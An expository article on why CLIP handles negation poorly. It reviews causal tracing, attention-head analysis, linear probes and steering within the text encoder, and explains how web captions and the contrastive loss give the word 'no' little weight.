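Suppose the "some" sentence scores 27.0 and the "no" sentence 24.0, so $d$ is 3.0. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern the researchers found.

| State copied from the "no" sentence | Score after copying | $d^*$ | CTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no", after layer 2 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| "no", after layer 6 | 26.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Full stop, after layer 6 | 25.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
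| End-of-text token, after layer 6 | 25.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| End-of-text token, after layer 12 | 24.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If the photo shows an empty street and the true caption is "There are no people", the two sentences swap roles. The researchers still copy states from the "no" sentence into the plain one, but the plain one is now the foil, so copying should raise its score. $d^*$ is therefore the foil's score after copying minus its score before. If the true caption scores 25.0, the foil 23.0 and the patched foil 24.5, then $d$ is 2.0, $d^*$ is 1.5 and the CTE is 0.75.

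Some of these values follow from CLIP's design. Before the first layer (layer 0 in the researchers' numbering), the two sentences differ only in the vector for "no" or "some", so copying that vector recreates the "no" sentence and the CTE is exactly 1. After layer 12, the CTE at the end-of-text token is also exactly 1, because CLIP computes the caption's embedding from that state alone. Positions before the negator always have a CTE of 0, since the causal mask makes their states the same in both sentences. The experiment can reveal the route from the negator at layer 0 to the end-of-text token after layer 12.

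Dividing by $d$ causes trouble when the original gap is close to zero. With a gap of 0.05, a change of 0.1 counts as an effect of 200 per cent. Quantmeyer and colleagues therefore sorted the items by the size and sign of $d$:

| | Clearly right ($d$ above 1) | Close to a tie | Clearly wrong ($d$ of −1 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" in the foil (240 items) | 81 | 145 | 14 |
| "No" in the true caption (250 items) | 72 | 150 | 28 |

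If the scores include CLIP's usual factor of 100, a gap of 1 corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.01, or odds of 2.7 to 1. On this measure, 60 per cent of the items are near ties. Clear errors are about twice as common when the true caption contains "no", as expected from affirmation bias. The asymmetry is far milder than on NegBench, where CLIP gets about 3 per cent of the negated answers right on VOC2007. In VALSE both sentences name the same object, so a visible object can't pull the answer towards a caption that names something else.

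### The route from "no" to the end-of-text token

The causal tracing maps use only the clearly right items, 153 of the 490. For the 81 with "no" in the foil, nearly all of the effect in layers 0 to 3 is at the negator. The effect there drops sharply at layer 4 and keeps falling until the last layer. It shifts to the last two tokens, the full stop and the end-of-text token, which matter about equally in layers 4 to 7. From layer 8 onwards, the effect is concentrated at the end-of-text token.

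Once attention has carried information from the state at "no" to later positions, changing that state has little further effect, even if it still encodes the negator. The drop at layer 4 therefore does not mean that the state has lost this information.

The high values in layers 0 to 3 also need careful interpretation. The effect at "no" is exactly 1 before the first layer, and it would stay at 1 if the encoder did nothing with the word. So a high value in layer 2 shows that the negation has not yet moved elsewhere, not that layer 2 is processing it.

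Quantmeyer and colleagues measured how localised the effect is in each layer, using the standard deviation of the CTE across positions from the negator onwards. The standard deviation is 0.4 if one of five positions has an effect of 1 and the others have none, and 0 if all five have the same effect. Localisation is high in layers 0 to 3 and 9 to 12, and low in the middle layers. No single position in the middle layers restores more than 60 per cent of the gap, so the researchers infer that the encoder combines information from several positions there.

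The full stop is a reasonable place for the encoder to combine "no" with "giraffes", because it comes after both words. But every sentence in the experiment ended with a full stop, and people who type "kitchen no toaster" into a search box usually leave it out. Without it, the encoder would have to use a different route, perhaps passing the information straight to the end-of-text token. The experiment didn't test how well that works.

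When the true caption is the one with "no", the map is broadly similar, except that the first token of the object's name ("people" in "There are no people.") already has a visible effect in the early layers. This effect is strongest in the middle layers. Quantmeyer and colleagues speculate that CLIP may require a stronger record of what to search for because confirming an absence means searching the whole image.

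That explanation is hard to accept, because the text encoder never receives the photo, so it produces the same states for "There are no people." whether the sentence is true or false. The maps could differ for two other reasons. The two groups contain different sentences, and a few repeated ones such as "There are no people." may strongly influence a group of 72. The CTE also depends on the photo's embedding, because it includes only the part of a change that alters the similarity to that photo. The same internal change can therefore have a large effect with a photo of an empty street and a small one with a photo of giraffes.

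### Attention heads that pick out the negator

Only attention can move information from "no" to the end of the sentence. Quantmeyer and colleagues looked for attention heads that give more weight to "no" than to the ordinary word in the same place. For each head, they took the attention weight from every position to "no" and subtracted the corresponding weight to "some" or "a" in the twin sentence. They kept the largest difference and averaged it over all the items.

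Only 8 per cent of heads, or 8 of the 96 in the encoder described earlier, had an average above 0.1. Most are in the early layers, and the strongest is in layer 4, where the effect leaves the negator in the tracing experiment. In head 2 of that layer, the extra attention to "no" comes from the full stop, one of the two positions that then carry the effect.

When the true caption contains "no", there is also extra attention from the first token of the object's name. The photo can't affect these weights, which supports the idea that the two groups of items differ in wording.

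To check whether the heads respond to "no" outside VALSE, the researchers took 554 sentences containing "no" from CANNOT, a dataset of negated sentences, such as "Medical organizations recommend no alcohol during pregnancy for this reason". They paired each sentence with a copy that replaces "no" with "some". Most of the selective attention was again in layers 1 to 4. Head 1 in layer 2 was the strongest, and head 2 in layer 4 was again among the stronger ones. These sentences are more varied than VALSE's and don't describe photos, so the heads apparently respond to the word "no" in general.

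A large attention weight means that a head reads the state at "no", but what it copies may not matter to the final score. Quantmeyer and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to switch the head off and see whether CLIP's answers get worse. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 Small, a text-only language model. Switching off a few heads, including head 11 in layer 5, made the model much less sensitive to negation. On a second set of sentences, xNot360, the same intervention moved the measure of sensitivity in the opposite direction. A head that seems to handle negation on one dataset can evidently play a different role on another.

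### The same route behind right and wrong answers

The heads attend to "no" in essentially the same pattern on the clearly right, nearly tied and clearly wrong items, so CLIP's mistakes don't seem to come from heads that overlook the word. Among the heads whose average attention to "no" is above 0.1, none has a correlation of 0.2 or more, in either direction, between that attention and the score $d$.

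The design partly explains this. The text encoder cannot account for CLIP being right about one photo and wrong about another when both come with the same pair of sentences. It could still process "no" better in some sentences than in others, which the correlations test, but they give no sign that attention to the negator decides the answer.

The encoder does register "no" in some form. Sammani and colleagues found that a simple classifier can tell negated captions from plain ones at layer 4 with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The fault therefore seems to come later, in how little the word changes the caption's match with a photo. Suppose the embeddings of "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes" have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The difference between them, $\delta$, then has a length of 0.32. If the two captions' scores for a photo differed by 0.01, the part of $\delta$ pointing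 along the photo's embedding would be only 3 per cent as long as $\delta$ itself, so nearly all of the change that "no" makes would have no effect on that photo's score.

The 0.95 is an assumption, but other evidence suggests that the two sentences end up close together. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots CLIP's text embeddings for pairs such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman". Different pairs form well-separated clusters, while the two members of each pair stay near each other. The plot is only a rough guide because it uses t-SNE, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and can distort distances.

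Quantmeyer and colleagues also looked at features of the items that might explain the score. Longer sentences have more similar embeddings with and without "no", which makes sense because one word is a smaller part of a longer sentence. Pairs with more similar embeddings tend to have lower scores, but the correlation is weak. It is −0.22 when "no" is in the foil and 0.03 when "no" is in the true caption. The second figure becomes −0.20 after removing a group of outliers that all have the caption "There are no people." Restricting the test to short sentences did not noticeably improve CLIP's accuracy.

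The size of the object in the photo matters somewhat more. The researchers measured the object's relative size with CLIPSeg, a program that marks where a named object is in a picture, and found a correlation of 0.32 with $d$. When they left out photos in which the object took up less than a tenth of the picture (43 per cent of the items), CLIP's accuracy was 85 per cent.

This analysis covers only items whose object is in the photo, so "no" is always in the foil, and a scorer that simply penalised "no" would get 100 per cent. The 85 per cent accuracy, though higher than the overall 68.6, therefore doesn't show that CLIP understands "no" when the object is visible. The correlation with size is better evidence, because a fixed penalty would give the same gap for a large giraffe as for a small one.

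A crude model of "no" can produce both the size effect and CLIP's modest accuracy. Suppose that "no" halves the influence of the noun and adds a constant, so that the "no" sentence scores half of what the plain sentence scores, plus 11.5. The plain scores here are again invented:

| Photo | "There are some giraffes" | "There are no giraffes" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe close up | 27.0 | 25.0 | "some" (right) |
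| Giraffe far away | 22.0 | 22.5 | "no" (wrong) |
| No giraffe | 20.0 | 21.5 | "no" (right) |

In this model, "no" has the same effect on the caption every time, and CLIP gets the distant giraffe wrong because the photo's embedding contains too little giraffe. This would explain why the route through the text encoder looks the same in right and wrong answers. It also predicts failure on NegBench. Half of the dog's influence remains, so the photo of a dog on a sofa has a higher similarity to "does not include a dog" than to "does not include a cat".

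With a correlation of 0.32, object size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the scores. CLIPSeg is built on CLIP, so it may also mark an object badly in the photos where CLIP represents it badly, which would strengthen the correlation. Quantmeyer and colleagues still take such effects as a warning that a VALSE score partly measures how easy the pictures are, rather than how well a model understands negation.

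The image encoder must at least represent whether there is a giraffe. Quantmeyer (2024) also traced this encoder in *How does CLIP process negation?*, the master's thesis behind the paper. In that preliminary result, the feed-forward networks seemed to matter more than attention, particularly in the early layers.

### Replications and other ways of locating negation

The tracing experiment was limited to 490 items with a single sentence form, and its maps are based on the 153 that CLIP got clearly right. Quantmeyer and colleagues point out that causal tracing was designed for things a model does reliably, such as recalling a simple fact, and CLIP does not handle negation reliably. They also replaced only one state at a time. If the full stop and the end-of-text token both encode "no" in layer 6, replacing one puts it in conflict with the other, and each may look less important than it is.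 Replacing both together would show their combined effect.

The closest thing to a replication is in medical imaging, where Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, used the same method on CLIP ViT-B/32 with chest X-rays. They paired captions of the form "There is no edema" and "There is severe edema", with "severe" replacing the vague "some". The effect was again concentrated in layers 0 to 3, dropped sharply at layer 4 and then gradually built back up at the end-of-text token.

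The study's 5,013 items cover only 13 medical findings. Each kind of sentence has one template, so the text encoder processes just 13 different sentence pairs, and items that share a finding differ only in their X-rays. "Severe" also adds its own meaning, so the gap between the two sentences mixes the effect of denying a disease with the effect of calling it serious. The agreement with the earlier map is still some evidence for the route, because the vocabulary and the pictures are completely different. It can't show that the route is the same for "without" or "not", or for a negator in the middle of a long caption.

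Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the early layers do most of the computation on negation. The tracing results don't establish this, since the effect at "no" would also be high before any computation had begun. They then used these results to train a model, making larger changes in the layers that had larger effects. This helped only a little. The model ranked the right caption first 49.5 per cent of the time with their preferred setting, compared with 47.8 per cent when the changes were spread much more evenly over the layers.

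In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) retrained one layer of CLIP's text encoder at a time, together with the final projection, and tested each version on CC-Neg and NegRefCOCOg. Retraining an early layer gave higher accuracy on both than retraining a late one. Xu attributes this to early layers being better at grammatical detail, such as which word a negator applies to.

This fits the tracing map, in which "no" has largely left its original position by layer 4. But changing an early layer also affects every later layer, so early layers might be the best place to train almost anything. Quantmeyer and colleagues mention research on language models that found the layer where an edit works need not be the layer that holds the information. The advantage of early layers also shrinks when several layers change together. On NegRefCOCOg, retraining the first six layers gave 64.55 per cent and retraining all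 twelve gave 63.18 per cent, a difference of six phrases out of 440.

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) switched off each of the 96 attention heads in the text encoder of a CLIP-style model for chest X-rays, one at a time. They recorded how this changed the similarity between one X-ray and the sentence "No evidence of pleural effusion." In the original model, only a few heads mattered. After retraining on opposite pairs of sentences and images, the helpful heads were mostly in the middle and late layers.

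This test used only one sentence and one image, so it is closer to a demonstration than a result. Measuring the change in similarity also doesn't locate negation, because a head that carries "pleural effusion" would change the similarity just as much as a head that carries "no". Subtracting the change for "Evidence of pleural effusion." would separate the two.

*How Language Models Process Negation* finds that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often answer questions with negation wrongly even though some of their components process it correctly. Attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts, and switching off the attention modules responsible greatly improves the answers. CLIP might have a similar problem, such as a late head that copies "giraffes" to the end-of-text token regardless of the negator. Quantmeyer and colleagues would have missed such a head because they searched for heads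 that attend to "no". Finding one would require switching off CLIP's late heads one by one and checking whether its answers on VALSE improve.

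## Reading and steering a negation direction inside the encoder

According to the tracing experiments, information about "no" reaches the end-of-text token around the middle of the encoder but often changes the score very little. Sammani and colleagues tried to read that information directly from the end-of-text state and then strengthen it so that it would have more effect on CLIP's score.

### A classifier that recognises negated captions

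They told GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, to write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions, varying the negators so that no one phrasing would dominate. Then they ran both sets through CLIP's text encoder, saved the end-of-text state at each layer, and trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's states. A probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the caption as negated if the sum is positive or original if it is negative.

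On captions held back from training, the probe at layer 4 was right at least 99 per cent of the time in all three sizes of CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14). Guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe was more accurate at the middle layers than at the first or last ones. This is consistent with Quantmeyer and colleagues' experiment, which also found the strongest attention heads for "no" at layer 4.

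A consistent difference between plain and negated captions therefore exists inside the encoder, even though the two kinds overlapped in Alhamoud and colleagues' plot.

But the 99 per cent score is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every negated caption contains a word such as "no", "without" or "missing", and its original normally doesn't. Searching for such words would probably work about as well as the probe. The probe could therefore succeed even if the encoder kept no record of what the caption denies.

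Caption length is another possible clue. The end-of-text token's position code depends on how many tokens come before it, and a negated caption is probably a little longer than its original. Varying the negators does not remove either shortcut.

### Pushing the state towards negation

The probe's weights are themselves a list of numbers as long as the state, so they define a direction: moving a state that way makes the probe more confident that the caption is negated. Sammani and colleagues borrowed this idea from TCAV, a method that looks for human concepts in a network's internal states. They used the direction for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal states while it runs. At layer $l$, they replace the end-of-text state $h^l$ with

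$$h^l_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,h^l + \alpha\,\lVert h^l\rVert\,\hat{w}^l$$

Here $\hat{w}^l$ is the probe's weight vector for that layer, scaled to length 1. Multiplying it by $\lVert h^l\rVert$, the length of the state, makes the two vectors equally long, so $\alpha$ alone sets their proportions. With $\alpha$ = 0.13, the new state is 87 per cent old state and 13 per cent negation direction. If the old state and the negation direction are at right angles, one step turns the state by about 8.5 degrees.

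The researchers steered the state at every layer, so the changes build up. Steering only the layers with accurate probes made no notable difference. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the results worse, presumably because the state lost too much information about the rest of the caption. They chose 0.13 because it gave the best accuracy, but they don't mention using a separate set of queries to choose it, so the reported accuracy may be slightly too high.

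Steering needs no images and leaves CLIP's weights alone. To test it, Sammani and colleagues wrote SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short search queries, with the help of a language model and human checking. Each has at most two objects, adjectives or actions plus one negation, as in "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". CLIP searches 25,000 COCO photos, and a photo counts as correct if a model judge accepts both the scene and the absence. The table gives the percentage of queries whose top-ranked photo passed, for three sizes of judge, measured in billions of parameters:

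| Model | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| NegCLIP | 46.0 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| CLIP retrained on 12 million pairs | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 |

Steering adds 7 to 9 points to plain CLIP, or roughly 65 to 85 queries, which is too many to attribute to chance. Sammani and colleagues also write that it surpasses every baseline. For the top-ranked photo, that is true only with the largest judge, where steering beats the retrained model by about 11 queries out of 900. With the two smaller judges, the retrained model leads by 20 queries and by 9. The results are best read as a tie, although steering used only 4,000 captions and the retrained model needed 12 million image-caption pairs.

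Further down the ranking, steering does come out ahead with all three judges. With the largest judge, 53.3 per cent of its top five photos pass, against 49.8 for the retrained model and 44.9 for plain CLIP. At least one of the five passes for 98.0 per cent of queries, up from 84.7. With the smaller judges, the 98.0 figure is 4 points lower, whereas their scores for every other model are within 2 points of the largest judge's, so 94 per cent is probably safer.

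The same paper has a test on unusual pictures, called N-COCO, with 10 queries such as "a book not made of paper" and "a giraffe but not outdoors". For each query, an image generator made 10 pictures that fit (such as a glass book) and 10 that don't, and a person checked them all. The top result was correct for 6 of the 10 queries with plain CLIP, 5 with each of two retrained models, and 8 with steering.

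Sammani and colleagues take this as a sign that steering generalises better than retraining, but 10 queries are very thin evidence. A model that found the right group of 20 pictures and then ordered them at random would get 5 of the 10 queries right on average, and 8 or more about one time in eighteen. Within the top three results, plain CLIP and the steered version both score 0.90, and random order would give 0.89.

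### What a fixed direction can't do

At each layer, the direction is the same for every query. Steering moves both "no toaster" and "no fridge" along $\hat{w}^l$, which isn't specific to either object.

The consequences are easiest to follow if the push comes only at the last layer. Apart from some rescaling, it then adds to each photo's score a bonus that depends on how well the photo matches the negation direction. The bonus depends on the photo, but is the same whichever object the query denies. Suppose one kitchen photo shows a toaster and no fridge, another shows a fridge and no toaster, and CLIP leans towards whatever the query mentions. The numbers are invented:

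| Query | Photo with toaster only | Photo with fridge only | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a kitchen with no toaster" | 0.28 | 0.26 | Wrong |
| "a kitchen with no fridge" | 0.26 | 0.28 | Wrong |
| "no toaster", 0.03 bonus for the fridge photo | 0.28 | 0.29 | Right |
| "no fridge", 0.03 bonus for the fridge photo | 0.26 | 0.31 | Wrong |

No choice of bonuses gets both queries right, because the fridge photo needs the larger bonus to fix the toaster query and the smaller one to fix the fridge query.

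Steering at earlier layers might avoid this. The end-of-text state determines what that token takes in from the rest of the caption at the next layer, so pushing that state towards negation could change how the token uses the state at "toaster". A fixed push would then strengthen mechanisms that already process the object. Sammani and colleagues steer at every layer, so this may be what happens, but their results don't show that it does.

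The gain may have a simpler explanation. The bonus may favour sparse pictures, which are less likely to contain anything a query might exclude, or steering may improve the match with the scene. Sammani and colleagues scored scene and absence separately for the NegBench captions, but they give only the joint score for steering on SimpleNeg, so their results don't show which part improved.

Several controls would settle the matter:

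- Test the probe on negators that its training captions never contained, and on captions where "no" denies nothing in the scene, such as "a no smoking sign". A probe that spots familiar words would miss the new negators and flag the sign.
- Train a probe to tell "a dog but no cat" from "a cat but no dog", with the two phrases in either order. The words are the same in both, so the probe needs a record of which object the denial applies to.
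- Steer along a random direction with the same strength. If the top result improves as often, the negation direction is nothing special.
- Compute a separate direction for each object, then swap them. If "no cat" works equally well with the direction taken from "no dog", the direction doesn't encode the object.

Sammani and colleagues report none of these. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports random-direction and swapping tests, but on the final embedding and without steering.

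### Random directions and swapped objects

Alshehri and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on the COCO photos that NegBench also uses. They began with queries of the form "a X" and "no X", where X is one of COCO's object categories. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct photo scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC for "a X" is 0.88, so CLIP is good at finding photos that contain the object. For "no X" it is 0.11, so a photo with the object scores higher than one without it 89 per cent of the time. The two queries rank the photos in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

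"No" and "not" do change the caption's embedding. The difference $\delta$ between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" is 31 per cent as long as an embedding. If the two embeddings are equally long, the cosine between them is about 0.95, the same value assumed for the giraffe captions in the previous section.

The differences also point in similar directions across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Random vectors with this many dimensions would average about zero, so the final embedding has something like a shared negation direction.

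The difference has the right sign. On average, $\delta$ lowers the score by 0.017 for photos that contain the object and raises it by 0.008 for photos that don't. Ranking photos by $\delta$ alone gives an AUC of 0.70. The problem is that the caption's score also includes the similarity to "X" itself, which favours photos with the object by more than the 0.025 by which $\delta$ favours photos without it.

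Part of $\delta$ might simply be a weakened "X". To remove it, Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding $t$ of the negated caption in two:

$$t = t_{\text{span}} + t_{\perp}$$

The part $t_{\text{span}}$ lies along the embedding of "a X", and the remainder $t_{\perp}$ is orthogonal to it. Any effect of the negator other than scaling the object's embedding up or down must therefore be in $t_{\perp}$. The remainders for different objects have an average cosine similarity of 0.65.

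For each of 77 objects, the researchers then compared the leftover with 1,000 random directions, also at right angles to "a X". Ranking photos by the leftover gave an average AUC of 0.65, against 0.50 for the random directions. The effect is real but weak, and a typical leftover did better than about 80 per cent of the random directions.

The swapping test is more informative. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked photos for one object using the leftover from another, such as the "dog" leftover for the query about cats, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.51. The AUC varied by only about 0.01 across 10,000 random reassignments, so the drop is not due to chance.

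The average cosine between the leftovers is 0.65, so about two thirds of their squared length is common to all objects. That common part remains after a swap and can't by itself help decide whether a photo contains a cat. The useful information is in the remaining third, which differs from object to object. The final embedding therefore contains a weak record of what the caption denies.

This casts some doubt on the idea that steering works by revealing a general negation direction. A probe trained on thousands of captions about different things will mostly learn what the captions share, and in the final embedding that shared part doesn't help CLIP reject the right object. If the same is true of SimpleNeg, the 7 to 9 points come either from how steering changes later layers or from something other than rejecting the denied object. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Alshehri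 and colleagues used bare queries such as "no dog" without a scene and worked only on the encoder's output. Repeating the swap on the states at layer 4 would help decide between these explanations.

### PeakPatch and the intermediate layers

The probes did better in the middle layers than at the end, which raises the possibility that CLIP has a fuller record of negation there and loses some of it on the way out. PeakPatch, a method by Lu, Chen and Chaterji (2026), builds on this idea. Their paper has the title *What CLIP Knows but Cannot Say*. PeakPatch keeps CLIP's weights frozen, takes states from its intermediate layers, and uses a small added network to correct the similarity score. Pokhrel and colleagues list its published results on NegBench's multiple-choice questions next to their own measurements of CLIP ViT-B/32:

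| Correct answer | CLIP, COCO | PeakPatch, COCO | CLIP, VOC2007 | PeakPatch, VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 69.1 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 99.7 |
| Hybrid | 39.3 | 60.7 | 59.0 | 62.2 |
| Negated | 6.8 | 63.2 | 3.3 | 57.9 |
| All questions | 39.3 | 74.3 | 38.7 | 65.5 |

A fixed penalty for "not" could not produce the large improvement on negated answers, as the dog-and-cat example showed. PeakPatch gets about 60 per cent of these questions right, so its correction must depend on which object the caption names and whether the photo shows it.

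That still doesn't require much grammar. A caption like "This image does not include a cat" names one object, so the network only needs to detect the negator and the cat. Hybrid captions are harder because the network has to work out which of two objects the "not" applies to, and a wrong option can swap them. PeakPatch improves much less on these captions. It is 3 points above plain CLIP on VOC2007, and on both sets it is only 11 or 12 points above the 50 per cent that a scorer using nouns and a fixed penalty would get. If the intermediate states do clearly record which object is negated, PeakPatch recovers little of that information.

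PeakPatch retrieves the right photo in the top five for 56.9 per cent of negated COCO captions, 9 points more than plain CLIP. But deleting the negated phrase from the caption gains nearly 6 points on its own, so most of PeakPatch's improvement could come from reducing the negated object's influence.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from CLIP itself. The added network could be inferring the denial by combining "there is a negator" and "there is a cat" from different places in the intermediate states. Pokhrel and colleagues' own method reaches 78.7 per cent on COCO without any intermediate states, but it uses a separate text model to find the negated phrase. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't prove that CLIP's encoder had computed what the caption denies. Giving the PeakPatch network only the final embeddings, and measuring how far its accuracy falls, would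 be a fairer test of whether the last layers lose anything.

*Not Just What's There* also combines early and late information, using an added module that takes states from the text encoder's first three layers along with its final output. The module learns to produce the embedding of the denied object alone, such as "dog" for "no dog". A separate two-layer network detects whether the caption contains a negation, using only the final embedding.

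### How much survives to the end

The final embedding still contains a signal that the caption includes a negation. The signal's length is 31 per cent of the embedding's, and it is similar enough across objects for one direction to capture much of it.

A record of which object is absent also survives, but it is much fainter. Alshehri and colleagues tested how far one could get by turning it up. They multiplied the leftover $t_{\perp}$ by a growing factor $\lambda$ before adding it back:

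$$t_\lambda = t_{\text{span}} + \lambda\, t_{\perp}$$

At $\lambda$ = 1 this is CLIP's ordinary embedding, and the AUC for a negated query is 0.12, meaning that CLIP scores the right photo above the wrong one only about 12% of the time. As $\lambda$ grows, the object's name matters less to the score, and the AUC rises to about 0.66.

Unlike Sammani and colleagues' steering, this method amplifies a different vector for each query, and computing that vector requires knowing the denied object in advance. The result is also well below CLIP's ability to detect the object itself, which is 0.88 on the same scale. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the amplified negation signal is about two fifths as strong as the signal for the object.

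The leftover works less well for some kinds of negation. For "neither A nor B", ranking photos by the leftover gives an AUC of 0.17, so turning it up makes CLIP favour the photos it should reject. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the leftover here mostly encodes that the two objects are prominent in the sentence. Across their object pairs, photos with neither object never had the highest average score for a "neither" query.

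For a plain "no X", the encoder registers the "no" and keeps some of its meaning in the final embedding, but the part that could change the search results is small compared with the noun's effect. For "neither", the final embedding contains little worth amplifying, so a fix would have to use information from earlier layers or from outside the encoder.

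## Why training gives "no" so little weight: web captions and radiology reports

The word "no" has very little effect on CLIP's final embedding, possibly because of the captions CLIP learned from, the way the contrastive loss uses them, or the use of a single vector per caption. Chest X-ray reports help distinguish these explanations because they routinely state what is absent.

### How often web captions mention what is missing

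OpenAI has not published the 400 million image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP, so outsiders can't count the negators in them. The nearest substitute is LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Park and colleagues examined it to explain why CLIP scored only 60.8 per cent on their face photos, and found negators in 2.91 million of its 414 million captions, or 0.70 per cent.

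In many of these captions, the negated thing isn't something a picture could show. One, for a rib recipe, contains "You will NOT fail with this technique". Another is about changing a car battery without losing settings. A model can't learn from such pairs how "not" should affect a caption's match with a photo, because here it should have no effect.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched LAION-2B for "not" and "n't" and found matches in 0.8 per cent of captions. After reading a sample of 100 matches, they estimated that about 0.1 per cent of all captions contain a negation that the image shows to be true. The search left out "no" and "without", so the real share is probably somewhat higher. By comparison, 3.2 per cent of LAION captions contain the word "black", which usually describes something visible.

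Their explanation is that caption writers follow the ordinary rules of conversation and give only as much information as the reader needs. Someone captioning a photo of a dog and a cat wouldn't normally add that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues tested this by paying people to caption the same 100 COCO photos under different instructions, and found that people rarely described absences unless asked to. With COCO's original instructions, 2 of the 100 captions contained a real negation, compared with 52 when the instructions asked for negation. Asking for longer captions didn't help, as none of 50 captions with at least 50 words contained a negation.

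Scarcity alone doesn't explain CLIP's failure. A tenth of a per cent of two billion captions is still two million, and Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that more of the same data hardly helps. They gave models a photo of an object and four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Three captions denied an attribute the object had, and the correct one denied an attribute it lacked. Five sizes of OpenCLIP chose correctly between 11.5 and 13.2 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 25. The researchers also compared 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion pairs. The largest set should contain about 25 times as many visible denials as the smallest, but the error rate stayed near 87 per cent.

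The items CLIP got right were roughly those where it misjudged the attribute itself. If it mistook a wooden table for a metal one, for example, it would be less likely to choose "not wooden" and so more likely to answer correctly by accident. Kamath and colleagues conclude that CLIP ignores the negation completely. The embedding evidence in the previous section counts against "completely", but the negator clearly had almost no influence on these answers.

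### What skipping "no" costs in one batch

The contrastive loss only compares captions within a batch, so how much the model gains by learning "no" depends on what else is in the batch.

Take a batch of four pairs. One photo shows a kitchen without a toaster, and its caption is "a kitchen with no toaster". The other three pairs have nothing to do with kitchens. Compare an encoder that uses "no" with one that skips it and gives the caption the embedding of "a kitchen with a toaster". The cosines below are invented, and the losses follow from them with CLIP's usual factor of 100:

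| Caption, compared with the photo of the toaster-free kitchen | Encoder uses "no" | Encoder skips "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "a kitchen with no toaster" (its own caption) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| "a dog on a sofa" | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| "a beach at sunset" | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "a football match" | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| **Loss for this photo** | **0.000007** | **0.00005** |
| **Loss if "a kitchen with a toaster" (0.26) replaces the football match** | **0.13** | **0.69** |

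In the original batch, both encoders give the right caption a probability close to 1, and skipping "no" raises the loss by less than 0.0001. When the batch also contains the same scene with a toaster, the encoder that skips "no" gives both kitchen captions the same embedding, so it assigns them equal probability. Its loss rises to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. That is 0.57 higher than the other encoder's loss, a gap about 12,000 times as large as in the original batch.

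OpenAI's batches were much larger, at 32,768 pairs, so a share of 0.1 per cent would mean about 33 captions with a visible denial. Even if every one of them had its exact counterpart in the same batch, which is far more than chance would provide, learning "no" would lower the loss by 0.57 on each of 66 photos. The average loss over the batch would fall by about 0.001. An untrained model starts with a loss of 10.4, so almost anything else the encoder could learn about captions would reduce it more.

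A large batch will also contain other kitchens, so the drop from 0.28 to 0.26 raises the loss more than in the example. But these kitchens usually differ in ways that captions state directly, such as the colour of the cupboards, and the encoder can use those words to separate them. It can also recover most of the lost 0.02 without learning to reject toasters, by giving "toaster" less weight after "no" so that the caption matches kitchens in general. This shortcut would look like the earlier giraffe example, in which "no" halved the influence of the noun.

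Kamath and colleagues make a similar point about captions that do contain a negation. These captions usually describe the most noticeable content of the picture before the negation. That description is enough to find the right image, so the model can ignore the negation and still achieve a low loss.

If this argument is right, adding more ordinary captions won't help much, which fits the comparison of training sets. Captions that differ only by a negation word should help if they appear in the same batch.

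### Word order and the "bag of words"

This argument is older than the benchmarks for negation. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) developed it in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* to explain why CLIP pays so little attention to word order. They built a test with more than 50,000 items in which a model chooses between a true caption and a rearranged one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored 63 per cent on relations like this and 62 per cent on matching properties to objects, while guessing would score 50 per cent on either task.

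They then asked how CLIP could be so good at retrieval despite this weakness. They shuffled the words of the captions in COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photos, and ran the usual retrieval tests. Most models performed almost as well as before. Cutting the photos into pieces and rearranging them had a similarly small effect. A model can evidently find the right photo from the caption's words without using their order, and such a model is called a bag of words.

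Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the same shortcut gives a low loss during training, because CLIP is effectively trained to do retrieval on web data. Web collections cover a huge range of subjects but contain few groups of images whose captions use the same words in different orders, so nothing pushes the encoder to learn word order.

To test this, they continued CLIP's training on COCO with such groups added to each batch. For every caption they made a false one by swapping words or phrases, and for every photo they added a similar photo with its own captions. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81 per cent on relations and 71 per cent on properties, with little loss on ordinary tasks. The architecture had not changed, so at least part of the weakness came from training.

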